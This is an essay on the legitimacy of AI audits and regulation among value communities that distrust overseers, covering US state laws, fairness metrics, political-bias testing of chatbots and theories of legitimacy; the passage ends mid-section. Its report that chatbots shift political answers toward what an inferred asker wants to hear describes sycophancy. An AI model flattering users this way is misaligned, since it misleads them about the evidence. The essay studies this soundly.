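# Legitimacy of AI Oversight Among Communities That Distrust the Regulators

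## What AI oversight is and what it means for it to be legitimate

AI oversight consists of the rules, tests, audits and enforcement that bodies outside an AI system's development team apply to its developers or users. These bodies include legislatures, government testing centres and private auditing firms. Any regulation is expensive to enforce where people do not accept the overseer's right to decide. Some religious, political and cultural groups do not accept that AI overseers have this right, because they see AI audits and regulators as promoting values they reject. Whether these groups can see oversight as legitimate, and whether it can last without their trust, are partly questions about AI and partly much older questions about political authority.

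Suppose an auditor examines software that ranks job applicants and reports that it recommends 30 of every 100 men for interview but only 20 of every 100 women. The auditor marks the gap as a failure and tells the vendor to close it. Staff at a civil rights organisation see the report as a technical finding, much like a failed brake test. Members of a conservative association see it as an ideological test, because they think a fair employer applies the same criteria to everyone and accepts the resulting totals. Both groups accept the figures but disagree about the rule in the auditor's standard that counts the gap as a failure.

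Both groups are value communities, meaning groups whose members share moral, religious, political or cultural commitments and judge institutions partly by them. The term fits the civil rights organisation as well as the conservative association, though it is easy to talk as if only the objectors had values.

### Who checks AI systems, and how

In the United States, several kinds of body oversee AI. State legislatures write rules, state attorneys general enforce them, and a centre in the federal Commerce Department tests advanced models. Private auditors also sell their services, and *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) lists Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC among them. Developers assess their own models too, but this is not oversight when the team that built a model assesses it, because nobody outside the team has checked the work. A company's separate internal auditors can provide some oversight.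 State law nevertheless relies heavily on what developers report about themselves.

California and New York were the first states to legislate on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and its amendments on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The heaviest duties in both states fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic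 risk, which broadly means an incident that harms more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California, or 24 hours if harm is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. Illinois has added compulsory outside audits. Colorado's 2024 AI law dealt with algorithmic discrimination, which is when an automated system causes unequal treatment or results for protected groups.

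An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system or its developer against a stated standard, done by someone separate from the builders. The standard may be a statute, an industry norm or the developer's own promise. The auditor tests the system's outputs or inspects the company's procedures, and records any departure from the standard. The audit has little effect unless someone with power over the developer acts on the findings, such as a regulator who sues or a customer who cancels a contract.

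New York's law follows this path but has each large developer write its own standard. Under *S. 8828*, the New York State Senate bill that amended the RAISE Act, the developer publishes a framework that includes the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. With each new model, it also publishes a summary of its risk assessments and of how much outside evaluators took part. If the developer breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, the Attorney General may seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California took the same approach. SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The state therefore enforces commitments that the company chose, which somewhat weakens the complaint that officials are imposing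 their values but gives a community that dislikes the company's values no say in the standard.

AI auditing draws on two traditions, which help explain why people can read the same report differently. Modern financial auditing dates from 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to issue audited statements to investors. Mökander, following a 1997 book by Michael Power, describes its primary function as producing comfort. Social scientists, by contrast, often use audits to expose an injustice and provoke a reaction. In a 2004 study that Mökander cites, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés that differed in the applicant's name, and the ones with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to bring a callback. A reader who suspects a campaign behind the audit of a hiring tool may therefore be right about where the method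 came from, but that does not settle whether the finding is true.

Suspicious readers also want to know who the auditor is and who paid, but published reports seldom include this. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier models from 0 to 2 for how fully they covered each of several topics. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators had tested and 0.15 on integrity, which covers how auditors are selected and paid. Only 3 of the 20 gave the auditors' backgrounds. On integrity, only three reports scored above zero, all from the developers Cohere and Google. All seven reports from outside evaluators (METR, Apollo Research and the British government's AI institute) scored zero. The scores measure only disclosure, so an evaluator with sound arrangements that it did not report would also score zero, but a distrustful reader could not tell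 whether the arrangements were sound.

### What legitimacy means

An overseer has sociological legitimacy to the extent that people accept its right to decide, even when they dislike a decision. It has normative legitimacy if it deserves that acceptance by some moral standard. An overseer can have one without the other, since the public may distrust a scrupulous auditor or trust a biased one. A community's complaints about an auditor are good evidence that the auditor lacks sociological legitimacy among its members. Whether the auditor also lacks normative legitimacy depends on how good their reasons are.

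Acceptance matters in practice because, as Scharpf (2007) argues in *Reflections on Multilevel Legitimacy*, legitimacy secures voluntary compliance with decisions that people do not want. A government without it needs extensive surveillance and sanctions, and perhaps has to suppress dissent. Scharpf's example is the scare over BSE, or mad cow disease, when Germany committed itself to destroying 400,000 cows. Animal protection groups, a value community, protested violently, the beef market recovered somewhat, and the authorities killed only 80,000. Two national ministers resigned, but European Union officials never had to face the protesters, even though the EU had mishandled the scare and its rules lay behind the slaughter.

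How much legitimacy an overseer needs depends on what it asks of people. The need rises with the severity and moral weight of the sacrifice and falls where people can opt out, as Scharpf (2009) observed in *Legitimacy in the multilevel European polity*. Scharpf adds elsewhere that when deeply held convictions are at stake, only very powerful arguments may keep people from refusing to comply or turning to violent protest. A church congregation sacrifices almost nothing when a company has to report the theft of an AI model. Regulators who decide what a tutoring program may tell the congregation's children about sex or God are asking a great deal of it, so they will need far more goodwill to start with.

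### Where acceptance comes from

Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, sorted legitimacy into three forms according to people's reasons for granting it. A body has pragmatic legitimacy when people support it because it serves their interests, and moral legitimacy when they think it does the right thing. It has cognitive legitimacy when it is so familiar and easy to understand that they take it for granted, as most shoppers do with food inspection.

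AI developers have a pragmatic reason to accept New York's RAISE Act, whatever their executives think of regulation. The law harmonises with California's SB 53 (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), so a company that already complies with one has less to do to comply with the other. People who fear catastrophic accidents may give the law moral approval. But AI oversight is too new to have cognitive legitimacy, since SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and the RAISE Act has not yet taken effect. Oversight therefore depends on self-interest and moral approval, both of which a hostile community will contest.

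*Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016) classes a body as accepted (people go along with it without much thought), proper (people have examined it and approved), debated, or illegitimate. A proper body is less secure than an accepted one, presumably because the next examination may go the other way. The paper also uses Hirsch and Andrews's older distinction between performance challenges, where critics charge that an organisation has failed at its job, and value challenges, where critics object to the job itself. A regulator can meet a performance challenge by working better, but if the conservative association objects to any audit that counts outcomes by sex, a more thorough audit will only make things worse.

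Political scientists who study the European Union have built a second account of legitimacy, which starts from the features of the institution. Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' participation and representation in making the rules, from output legitimacy, which comes from rules that solve problems. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) added throughput legitimacy, which concerns the process in between, including whether officials answer for their decisions, whether citizens can see the records, and whether organised groups get a hearing. Schmidt matches input to Abraham Lincoln's government by and of the people and output to his government for the people, and describes throughput as government *with* the people. Gains or losses in one kind affect the others. Schmidt (2019) argued in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy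 in the EU?* that good procedure is indispensable but cannot replace elections or results.

A regulator can have one kind of legitimacy without another. In Scharpf's 2009 account, the European Union had output legitimacy without input legitimacy, because it regulated medicines, food and product safety effectively but lacked Europe-wide parties, Europe-wide media and a government that voters could remove. New York's new AI office is nearly the reverse. An elected legislature and governor created it, so its input legitimacy is sound. It has no output record yet, because the law is not in force and the office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026, as Spangler reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). Its throughput legitimacy is mixed. From 2028 it must send an annual report to the governor and to legislative leaders of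 both the majority and the minority, which gives the party out of power a view of its work. However, companies' incident reports are exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law, and the annual report will present them only in anonymised and aggregated form. Officials have security reasons for this, but a citizen who already doubts the office will not be able to check its judgement on any particular case.

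Input legitimacy also requires the side that loses a vote to go along with the result, which Scharpf, borrowing a phrase, calls "losers' consent." Consent is much easier for a community that can hope to win the next argument over AI rules than for a small religious minority that may expect to lose every time.

### Distrust and durability

The remedy for distrust depends on what people distrust. Some distrust only a rule. The conservative association might object to the auditor's treatment of the 30 and the 20 and still trust the same auditor to look for security holes, in which case changing the standard, or granting an exemption from it, would probably be enough. Others distrust the rule-maker. They would accept the same standard from an office run by different people, and a new appointment or a change of government may win their trust, though it might also alienate their opponents.

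Distrust of the whole system is harder to deal with. A person who has given up on the legislature, the agencies, the courts and the universities that train the experts will see an amended rule as one more product of the same institutions. A check that does not depend on the word of those institutions, such as one by an auditor the community already trusts, might help, but even that would likely take years. Overseers can easily misjudge which kind of distrust they face, because public consultations and lawsuits address particular rules. People who have lost faith in the system therefore tend to object to a rule, and may be no happier once they have won.

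Durability is a regime's ability to keep its rules, staff, independence and compliance through changes of government and public mood. The RAISE Act faced a threat to its durability eight days before Hochul signed it. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they judge to impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine covers the order in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). There are some signs of strength. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, see a consensus emerging around published safety frameworks despite the federal hostility. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, called mandated transparency "the right starting point"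 in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York also charges the office's running costs to the large developers, which should give it some protection from budget cuts. Its staff and independence are more exposed, because the office reports to the state's Superintendent of Financial Services. If a later superintendent left the incident reports unread, the regime would have failed to last even if the statute remained unchanged.

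## Are AI audits value-laden? The argument step by step

The complaint that AI audits carry alien values can take the form of an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI audit is value-laden, meaning that its result depends on a choice about what matters and not only on facts.
2. People reasonably disagree about that choice.
3. A state body should not impose values about which people reasonably disagree.
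4. Therefore an AI audit that a state body runs or requires lacks normative legitimacy.

The conclusion follows from the three premises, even if the auditor is honest and measures everything correctly. But the premises are not equally strong. Nearly every audit depends on some value choice, but the amount of disagreement varies greatly between kinds of audit, and a general ban on imposing disputed values would rule out most of the law.

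### Where the choices enter

Before an auditor measures anything, someone has to decide which harms to look for and who might suffer them, then choose the standard the system should meet, as Birhane, Steed and colleagues describe in *AI auditing* (2024). The standard may be as loose as a list of principles or as exact as the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted for hiring in 1978. Under that rule, a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate counts as evidence of discrimination. The hiring software that recommended 30% of men and 20% of women fails because the women's rate is two-thirds of the men's, but it would pass if the threshold were three-fifths.

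Brake inspectors also rely on a value choice, since somebody set the longest acceptable stopping distance by weighing deaths against the cost of better brakes. Hardly anyone calls the brake test ideological, because drivers broadly agree with the trade-off or never think about it. So being value-laden is not enough to discredit an audit. The complaint has force only if people actually disagree about the choice, and it is stronger if the auditor had no neutral option.

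### Discrimination audits and the choice between equalities

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that a system usually cannot treat groups equally on every measure, so an auditor usually cannot avoid taking sides by demanding that it do so. Chouldechova was responding to a dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had correctly reported in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. The vendor replied, also correctly, that a high score was about equally accurate for both races.

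For each group, four quantities matter:

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who do reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who do reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags.

Chouldechova's identity ties them together:

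FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

It follows from counting. The tool correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the whole group. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the wrong flags make up p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV of the group. Dividing this by 1 − p, the share who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 people each. In group A, half of the people reoffend. The tool flags 400 of these 500 and wrongly flags 100 of the other 500, so the false positive rate is 20%. In group B, 20% reoffend. The tool flags 160 of these 200 and wrongly flags 40 of the other 800, so the rate is 5%. A flag is equally reliable in both groups and the tool misses reoffenders equally often, yet a person in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in group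 B.

The auditor could insist on equal false positive rates, but the tool would then do worse on another measure. Raising group B's rate to 20% would wrongly flag another 120 people, and a flag in that group would be right only half the time. Lowering group A's rate to 5% while keeping flags 80% reliable would allow only 100 correct flags, so the tool would miss 80% of group A's reoffenders. The groups can match on all these measures only if their base rates are equal or the tool makes no mistakes.

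Which equality matters depends on which errors seem worse. Defendants have most reason to care about wrongful flags, judges about whether a flag means the same thing for everyone, and potential victims about missed reoffenders. The base rate is also open to dispute, because official records capture arrests or convictions, and a group that the police watch closely will have more of both. Publishing every rate without a verdict seems sensible, but it leaves the choice to whoever acts on the report. A legislature has a better claim than a private auditor to make that choice, though Colorado's discrimination law has drawn a lawsuit.

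### Safety tests and the cost of error

Auditors who test for catastrophic risk make a different kind of choice. Their evidence is always incomplete, so they have to decide how much is enough. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. He thought we should want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of reaching a wrong verdict inductive risk.

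Let p now stand for an auditor's probability, after testing, that a model would seriously help someone build a biological weapon. Holding back a harmless model is a false alarm, and clearing a dangerous one is a miss. Holding the model back has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm, while clearing it has an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. These are equal at the threshold

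p* = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

An auditor who wants to minimize expected loss should hold the model back whenever p is above p*. If a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of 99, the threshold is 1%. If the losses are 1 and 9, it is 10%. Two auditors who run the same tests and agree that p is 4% will therefore give opposite verdicts if one uses the first pair of losses and the other uses the second, although neither has misread the evidence.

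The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists could report the probability and leave the decision to others. Rudner had anticipated this, pointing out that a scientist who reports 4% has accepted that the evidence is good enough to support that figure. Heather Douglas added in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that value choices come in even earlier. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists had to classify slides of rat livers, some of which were borderline. Counting a borderline slide as a tumour makes a false alarm more likely, and not counting it makes a miss more likely. An AI tester makes a similar choice when deciding whether a half-useful answer about a pathogen counts as help.

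Developers already make these trade-offs in public. Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that it had temporarily widened its safety margin against attempts to bypass the model's cyber safeguards, accepting more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses while it worked to reduce the false alarms. New York's RAISE Act leaves the thresholds for catastrophic risk to the developers, so each company in effect chooses how to weigh false alarms against misses for everyone a miss might harm.

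Still, the disagreement here is narrower than in discrimination audits, because nobody in the argument wants an engineered epidemic. The two auditors differ over how harmful delay would be and how many people an accident would kill. Much of that is forecasting, so better evidence could bring them closer together.

### Political neutrality and its missing baseline

Conservatives who object to the values in AI audits have also written their own audit standard. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It limits federal agencies to buying large language models, the systems behind chatbots, that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty where information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", they must not slant responses towards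 "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily find out about them.

Some of the behaviour that prompted the order, such as an image generator changing the race or sex of the Founding Fathers, would bother almost anyone who cares about accuracy. But the order's definition of DEI goes much further, covering the "incorporation" into models of concepts such as systemic racism and unconscious bias, which are partly empirical claims that social scientists test and dispute. A model that accurately reported the evidence on unconscious bias might satisfy the first principle and breach the second.

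The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how agencies carry out presidential policy, turned the order into purchasing rules in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), also known as memo M-26-04. The memo restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI" and leaves "ideological dogmas" undefined. Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, summary documents on the model and its test scores, guidance for users, and a channel for reporting outputs that breach the principles. For more assurance, they may also request the standing instructions that steer the model, its content filters, the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests, and any changes the developer made to comply with another government's regulations, presumably including those of a US state or the European Union.

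The memo sets no benchmark or pass mark. The order also allows vendors to meet the neutrality principle by disclosing their ideological judgements, so a developer could in theory keep a slant as long as it disclosed it. The duty is more about transparency than neutrality, which makes it less intrusive than its wording suggests.

Agencies have since taken different approaches. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, proposed a contract clause that repeated the ban on favouring DEI (Venable, *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI*, 2026). Companies found the principles vague, and a coalition of contractors protested that its members could not "guarantee model neutrality" (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). The version the agency issued that autumn mostly drops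 the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and asks for "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers. But the government keeps the right to test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and to suspend their use at any time (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). Weeks later a Pentagon official told the armed services that they must comply with the White House directives and supplied template contract language (Harper, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, 2026).

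A tester who looks for ideological content needs a baseline, a description of a neutral answer. Researchers and companies have tried several baselines, which give conflicting results for the same models, much as agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct often disagree about the same firm.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that measures the company's models against its own published rules of model behaviour. Staff wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A version of GPT-5 then scored each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults, including dismissing the user's view, presenting opinions as the model's own and covering only one side. The GPT-5 models stayed close to objective on neutral questions and had about 30% less bias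 than older models. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That share is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of US conversations with the company's chatbot touch on politics or social issues. If ChatGPT's users are similar, the rate for political answers would be up to about 0.2%, which is still low, at least by OpenAI's rules.

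Anthropic chose symmetry as its test of political bias. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), testers gave each model 1,350 pairs of requests that approached the same issue from opposite sides, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were equally helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Anthropic's own two models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic had a motive to look neutral, since it published during what Fortune (2025) described as an intensifying campaign against "woke AI", but it ranked two rivals slightly above itself. The grading is also open to doubt. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, when used as an alternative grader, sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite but never did what the user had asked. Human graders agreed with each other in only 85% of cases.

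Requiring symmetry is also a value choice. Anthropic's graders looked for similar "strength of evidence" on each side, but the evidence on a political question is sometimes lopsided, and a truthful model would lose marks for reflecting that. Someone also has to decide which disputes are open enough to be presented as having two sides. Anthropic acknowledged that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

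Public opinion provides another baseline. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) compared six models' answers with the survey answers of Democrats and Republicans. On the 500 questions that divide the parties most, the models were closer to Democrats on 70–77% of items. When the researchers added one sentence in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share fell to 14–43%, and GPT-5 was among the models that shifted most. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the share rose only to 85–93%, partly because there was less room to move. Asked which answer an unidentified asker wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time.

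This complicates both sides of the argument. Models do lean left under the usual test conditions, so conservatives are right about that. But conservative users may get quite different answers, which a single score does not capture. A government tester could also change the result by mentioning an employer. When the researchers said they worked for either a liberal or a conservative think tank, the same lopsided pattern appeared in a weaker form.

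Washington Post journalists counted the arguments in chatbots' answers to political questions. Schaul (2026) reported in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* that 80% of answers from OpenAI's model contained only left-leaning positions, while Google's Gemini presented both sides more than 90% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Even Arya, which the right-wing site Gab says it built on conservative principles, leaned left far more often than right. OpenAI and Google could not reproduce the one-sided answers. The Post limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second view, although Gemini usually included one. Gemini offered arguments on both sides of whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources,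 and many people would call that balance a moral failure.

The most promising baseline may be what users regard as fair. Researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford showed chatbot answers to a representative sample of 10,000 Americans, who preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their party, according to Schaul. Many models can produce such answers after a small change to their instructions, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Asking users does not rely on an expert's idea of the political centre, and it directly measures the acceptance that an overseer needs. But it cannot detect an error that both parties share, and the centre it finds will move with public opinion.

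### May a state body impose contested values?

Both discrimination and neutrality audits, then, involve choices that reasonable people dispute. The argument against them still needs the premise that the state should not impose disputed values. John Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993), the best-known attempt to explain how a state can treat people of opposed beliefs fairly, gives good reason to doubt that premise. Rawls thought that free people will always disagree about religion, morality and the good life. If the state could act only on undisputed values, it could hardly act at all, and leaving AI unregulated would also favour some people's values over others'.

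Rawls's own test is more modest. The state exercises power legitimately when it acts under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal people, could reasonably be expected to endorse. The test applies to the constitution and not to each law made under it, so a citizen can think a law mistaken and still have reason to accept it. On the most basic questions, officials should also rely on public reason, meaning arguments that citizens of other faiths and philosophies could recognise as reasons. Equal treatment and physical safety qualify, but scripture and secular theories of the whole of human life do not.

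Rawls hoped for an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same political principles for different reasons. Tests for catastrophic risk could plausibly attract that kind of support. A Catholic might support them because life is sacred, a utilitarian because mass death causes enormous suffering, and a libertarian because nobody may endanger others without their consent. Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while it is too weak to win. An audit regime based on such a truce is likely to collapse when power changes hands.

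Discrimination audits are harder, because both sides can offer public reasons. The civil rights organisation appeals to fair opportunity and the conservative association to equal treatment. Rawls accepted that public reason often allows several answers and that citizens then have to vote. Members of the association who lose the vote can fairly call the rule wrong, but their disagreement alone does not make it illegitimate. A charge of illegitimacy is much stronger when an auditor's standard presupposes a view of life as a whole. An auditor would be imposing such a view by failing a tutoring program either for treating a religious view of marriage as respectable or for not teaching it.

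Religious critics reject the terms on which Rawls offers this. Nicholas Wolterstorff, a Christian philosopher, argued in *Religion in the Public Square* (1997) that many believers think their faith obliges them to settle questions of justice by it. Asking them for other reasons means asking them to separate their politics from their faith, and secular citizens seldom have to make a similar separation. Rawls later allowed religious arguments at any time, provided that adequate public reasons follow in due course. Christopher Eberle, in *Religious Conviction in Liberal Politics* (2002), found this still too strict. He argued that believers should look hard for public reasons but may support a law even if they find none. Rawls's test is also hard to apply to a distrustful community, because it asks only what "reasonable" citizens could accept, and these are, roughly, people already willing to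 cooperate on his terms. The test leaves out a congregation that rejects those terms, but the overseer still has to deal with it.

Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier proposed a more accommodating rule in 2009. Under this rule, citizens need not share reasons for a law, but each must have sufficient reason to prefer it to having no law on the matter, and a religious reason can count against the law. Catastrophic-risk tests would probably pass. More audits for discrimination and content would fail or at least need exemptions. But a small minority could also block rules that protect other people.

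Perfectionists, who think the state should help people live good lives, object from the opposite direction. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that governments may act on the judgement that some ways of life are better than others. In a later essay, he criticised Rawls for wanting governments to enforce principles of justice without claiming they are true, when their truth is the best reason to enforce them. If Raz is right, a regulator who checks whether companion chatbots damage users' marriages should not apologise for imposing a value, and has to ask only whether the value is sound.

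A group that attacks AI audits has to decide which of these positions it holds. If it wants the state to stop chatbots from teaching children a view of sex that it thinks is false, it wants the state to promote a contested value. It can still argue that the auditor's values are wrong, but not that auditors should impose no values. The 2025 executive order has the same problem, since it demands neutrality from developers while calling DEI one of the most "destructive" ideologies.

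### Which audits carry the most contested values

Audits that compare a company's conduct with its own published promises, as under New York's law, involve few contested value judgments, and so do tests of whether outsiders could steal a model. Catastrophic-risk tests involve somewhat more, since the verdict depends on how harmful delay would be compared with disaster, but nearly everyone shares the aim of preventing catastrophe. These tests become more contentious when the remedy is to block information that ordinary users want.

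Discrimination audits that compare results between groups involve considerably more value judgment. Where base rates differ, the mathematics leaves no neutral option, and the possible choices match a long-standing political division. Audits of political neutrality involve the most, because the parties disagree about the baseline itself. This is also a practical worry, because whoever controls the government can redefine "neutral" without changing a word of the contract. So far the effect on commercial products seems small. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that, of seven chatbots given political quizzes, only Grok had changed much as Washington's politics shifted.

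These categories are broad, and one audit can contain different kinds of tests. An auditor can run Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé test on hiring software, changing only the applicant's name. The executive order uses the same logic to criticize a model that would celebrate the achievements of every race except white people. The conservative association could accept the résumé test and still reject the four-fifths rule, so an audit that includes both would be better if it reported them separately.

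## Why people distrust an overseer: opposed values, suspected bias, group loyalty or party cues

People can have a sound objection to an audit and still distrust the auditor for a different reason. The conservative association that rejects counting interview recommendations by sex has a serious argument, but many of its members may never have read the auditor's standard. Some may have heard that the auditor's director donates to Democrats. Others may feel that the report insults people like them, or may agree with whatever their senator said about it. A pollster would count them all as distrusting the auditor, but a new standard would win over only those who object to what the old one says.

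### Four explanations and their remedies

The simplest explanation is that people understand a rule and think it is wrong because they hold different values. Their distrust should then focus on value-laden rules, such as those on group outcomes or political balance, and not on technical ones. It should also outlast a change of director, because the rule stays the same. Better evidence will not help, since nobody disputes the facts. The remaining options are to change the rule, grant an exemption, or rely on losers' consent, in which people accept a decision they opposed.

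People who suspect bias may accept the rule but expect the auditor to enforce it only against their own side. They would probably trust the same test if another body ran it, and their trust in the auditor is likely to rise or fall with each new appointment to it. Politically mixed boards, open methods and disclosure of who funds the auditor should help, provided the auditor is impartial.

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, has an explanation based on group loyalty, which he calls identity-protective cognition. One citizen's opinion of an AI audit has almost no effect on policy, but holding an opinion the group rejects can mean losing friends or standing at church. People therefore tend, without noticing, to look for faults in findings that threaten their group. If Kahan is right, people whose group favors a piece of hiring software will trust an auditor who clears it but doubt the same auditor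 for condemning it, and those most attached to the group will do this most. An overseer would then need messengers from inside the group, and findings that members can accept without feeling disloyal.

People may also take cues from party leaders or from industry, since few voters have time to study AI regulation. In the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen's *Party over Policy* (2003), students supported or opposed a welfare proposal largely according to which party they believed had backed it. Opinions formed this way should shift when a leader speaks or changes position, and be vague where leaders have said little. The remedy is to persuade the leaders, or to expose a company that is paying for the message.

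The same person can distrust an overseer for all four reasons. For example, someone may follow a senator because the senator shares their values, and may suspect an auditor of bias because the senator does.

### An experiment on the HPV vaccine

Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2010), in *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?*, tested how cultural values affect people's response to expert argument. They studied the dispute over whether American schools should require girls to be vaccinated against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. They placed each participant on two scales. One ran from hierarchical to egalitarian, according to how far the person thought rights and duties should depend on things like sex and class. The other ran from individualist to communitarian. They expected hierarchical individualists to see the most danger in the vaccine, because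 a mandate seems to condone sex outside traditional norms and takes a decision away from families. They expected egalitarian communitarians to see the least.

A 2007 online survey covered 1,538 American adults. One group of 254 rated the vaccine's risks and benefits without reading anything about the dispute. A second group of 252 first read one argument for universal vaccination and one against, both from unnamed experts. The remaining 1,032 read the same two arguments, each with a photograph of a fictional professor and a list of his books. One professor had supposedly written *The War on American Manhood*, and another *Three Social Evils: Sexism, Racism, and Homophobia*. Earlier volunteers had confirmed that readers would associate each professor with the intended cultural type. All the professors were white men, so that race and sex would not affect the result, and the researchers assigned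 them to the two sides at random.

The table gives the estimated perception of risk on a four-point scale, where a higher number means more worry.

| Who made the arguments | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no arguments) | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Unnamed experts | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Experts who took the side their values suggested | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
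| Experts who took the opposite side | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |
| Experts equally close to the reader in values | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |

The two types hardly differed before they read anything. They disagreed more after reading balanced arguments, and more still when each type saw an expert like themselves making the case they already leaned towards. When the experts swapped sides, the gap shrank to its original size.

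The effect is easy to overstate. The figures for experts on expected or opposite sides are estimates from a statistical model that assumes the closest possible match between reader and expert, not averages from people who saw such a match. Among people who saw named experts, values and the choice of expert together accounted for only 7% of the variation in answers. The arguments also made both groups more worried, egalitarian communitarians by 0.30 and hierarchical individualists by 0.71.

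Kahan and colleagues advised against staging a swap of experts, because people who notice the staging will trust the message even less. They pointed to Texas, where Governor Rick Perry, a conservative Republican, ordered a vaccine mandate in 2007. His support might have reassured other conservatives, but the legislature overturned the order after it emerged that the vaccine's manufacturer, Merck, had contributed to his campaign. The researchers preferred openly bringing people of varied values into both sides of a debate, which also cut the gap substantially in their estimates.

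Hepatitis B is also sexually transmitted, but most American states added its vaccine to their childhood schedules without controversy, according to the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group. The group also notes that national coverage stayed above 90% while legislatures were arguing over HPV. Parents presumably had the same values in both cases, but only the HPV vaccine reached them as a political question, which suggests that early publicity matters a great deal. AI overseers may have only a short time to establish a routine before their work becomes a party issue, and in some areas that time has already passed.

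### Ordinary updating and the replication record

In *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019), the political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued that much of the evidence in this line of research fits a simpler account equally well, in which people try to be accurate but differ in what they already believe and which sources they find credible. On this account, people can read the same evidence and drift apart without wishing to protect a group.

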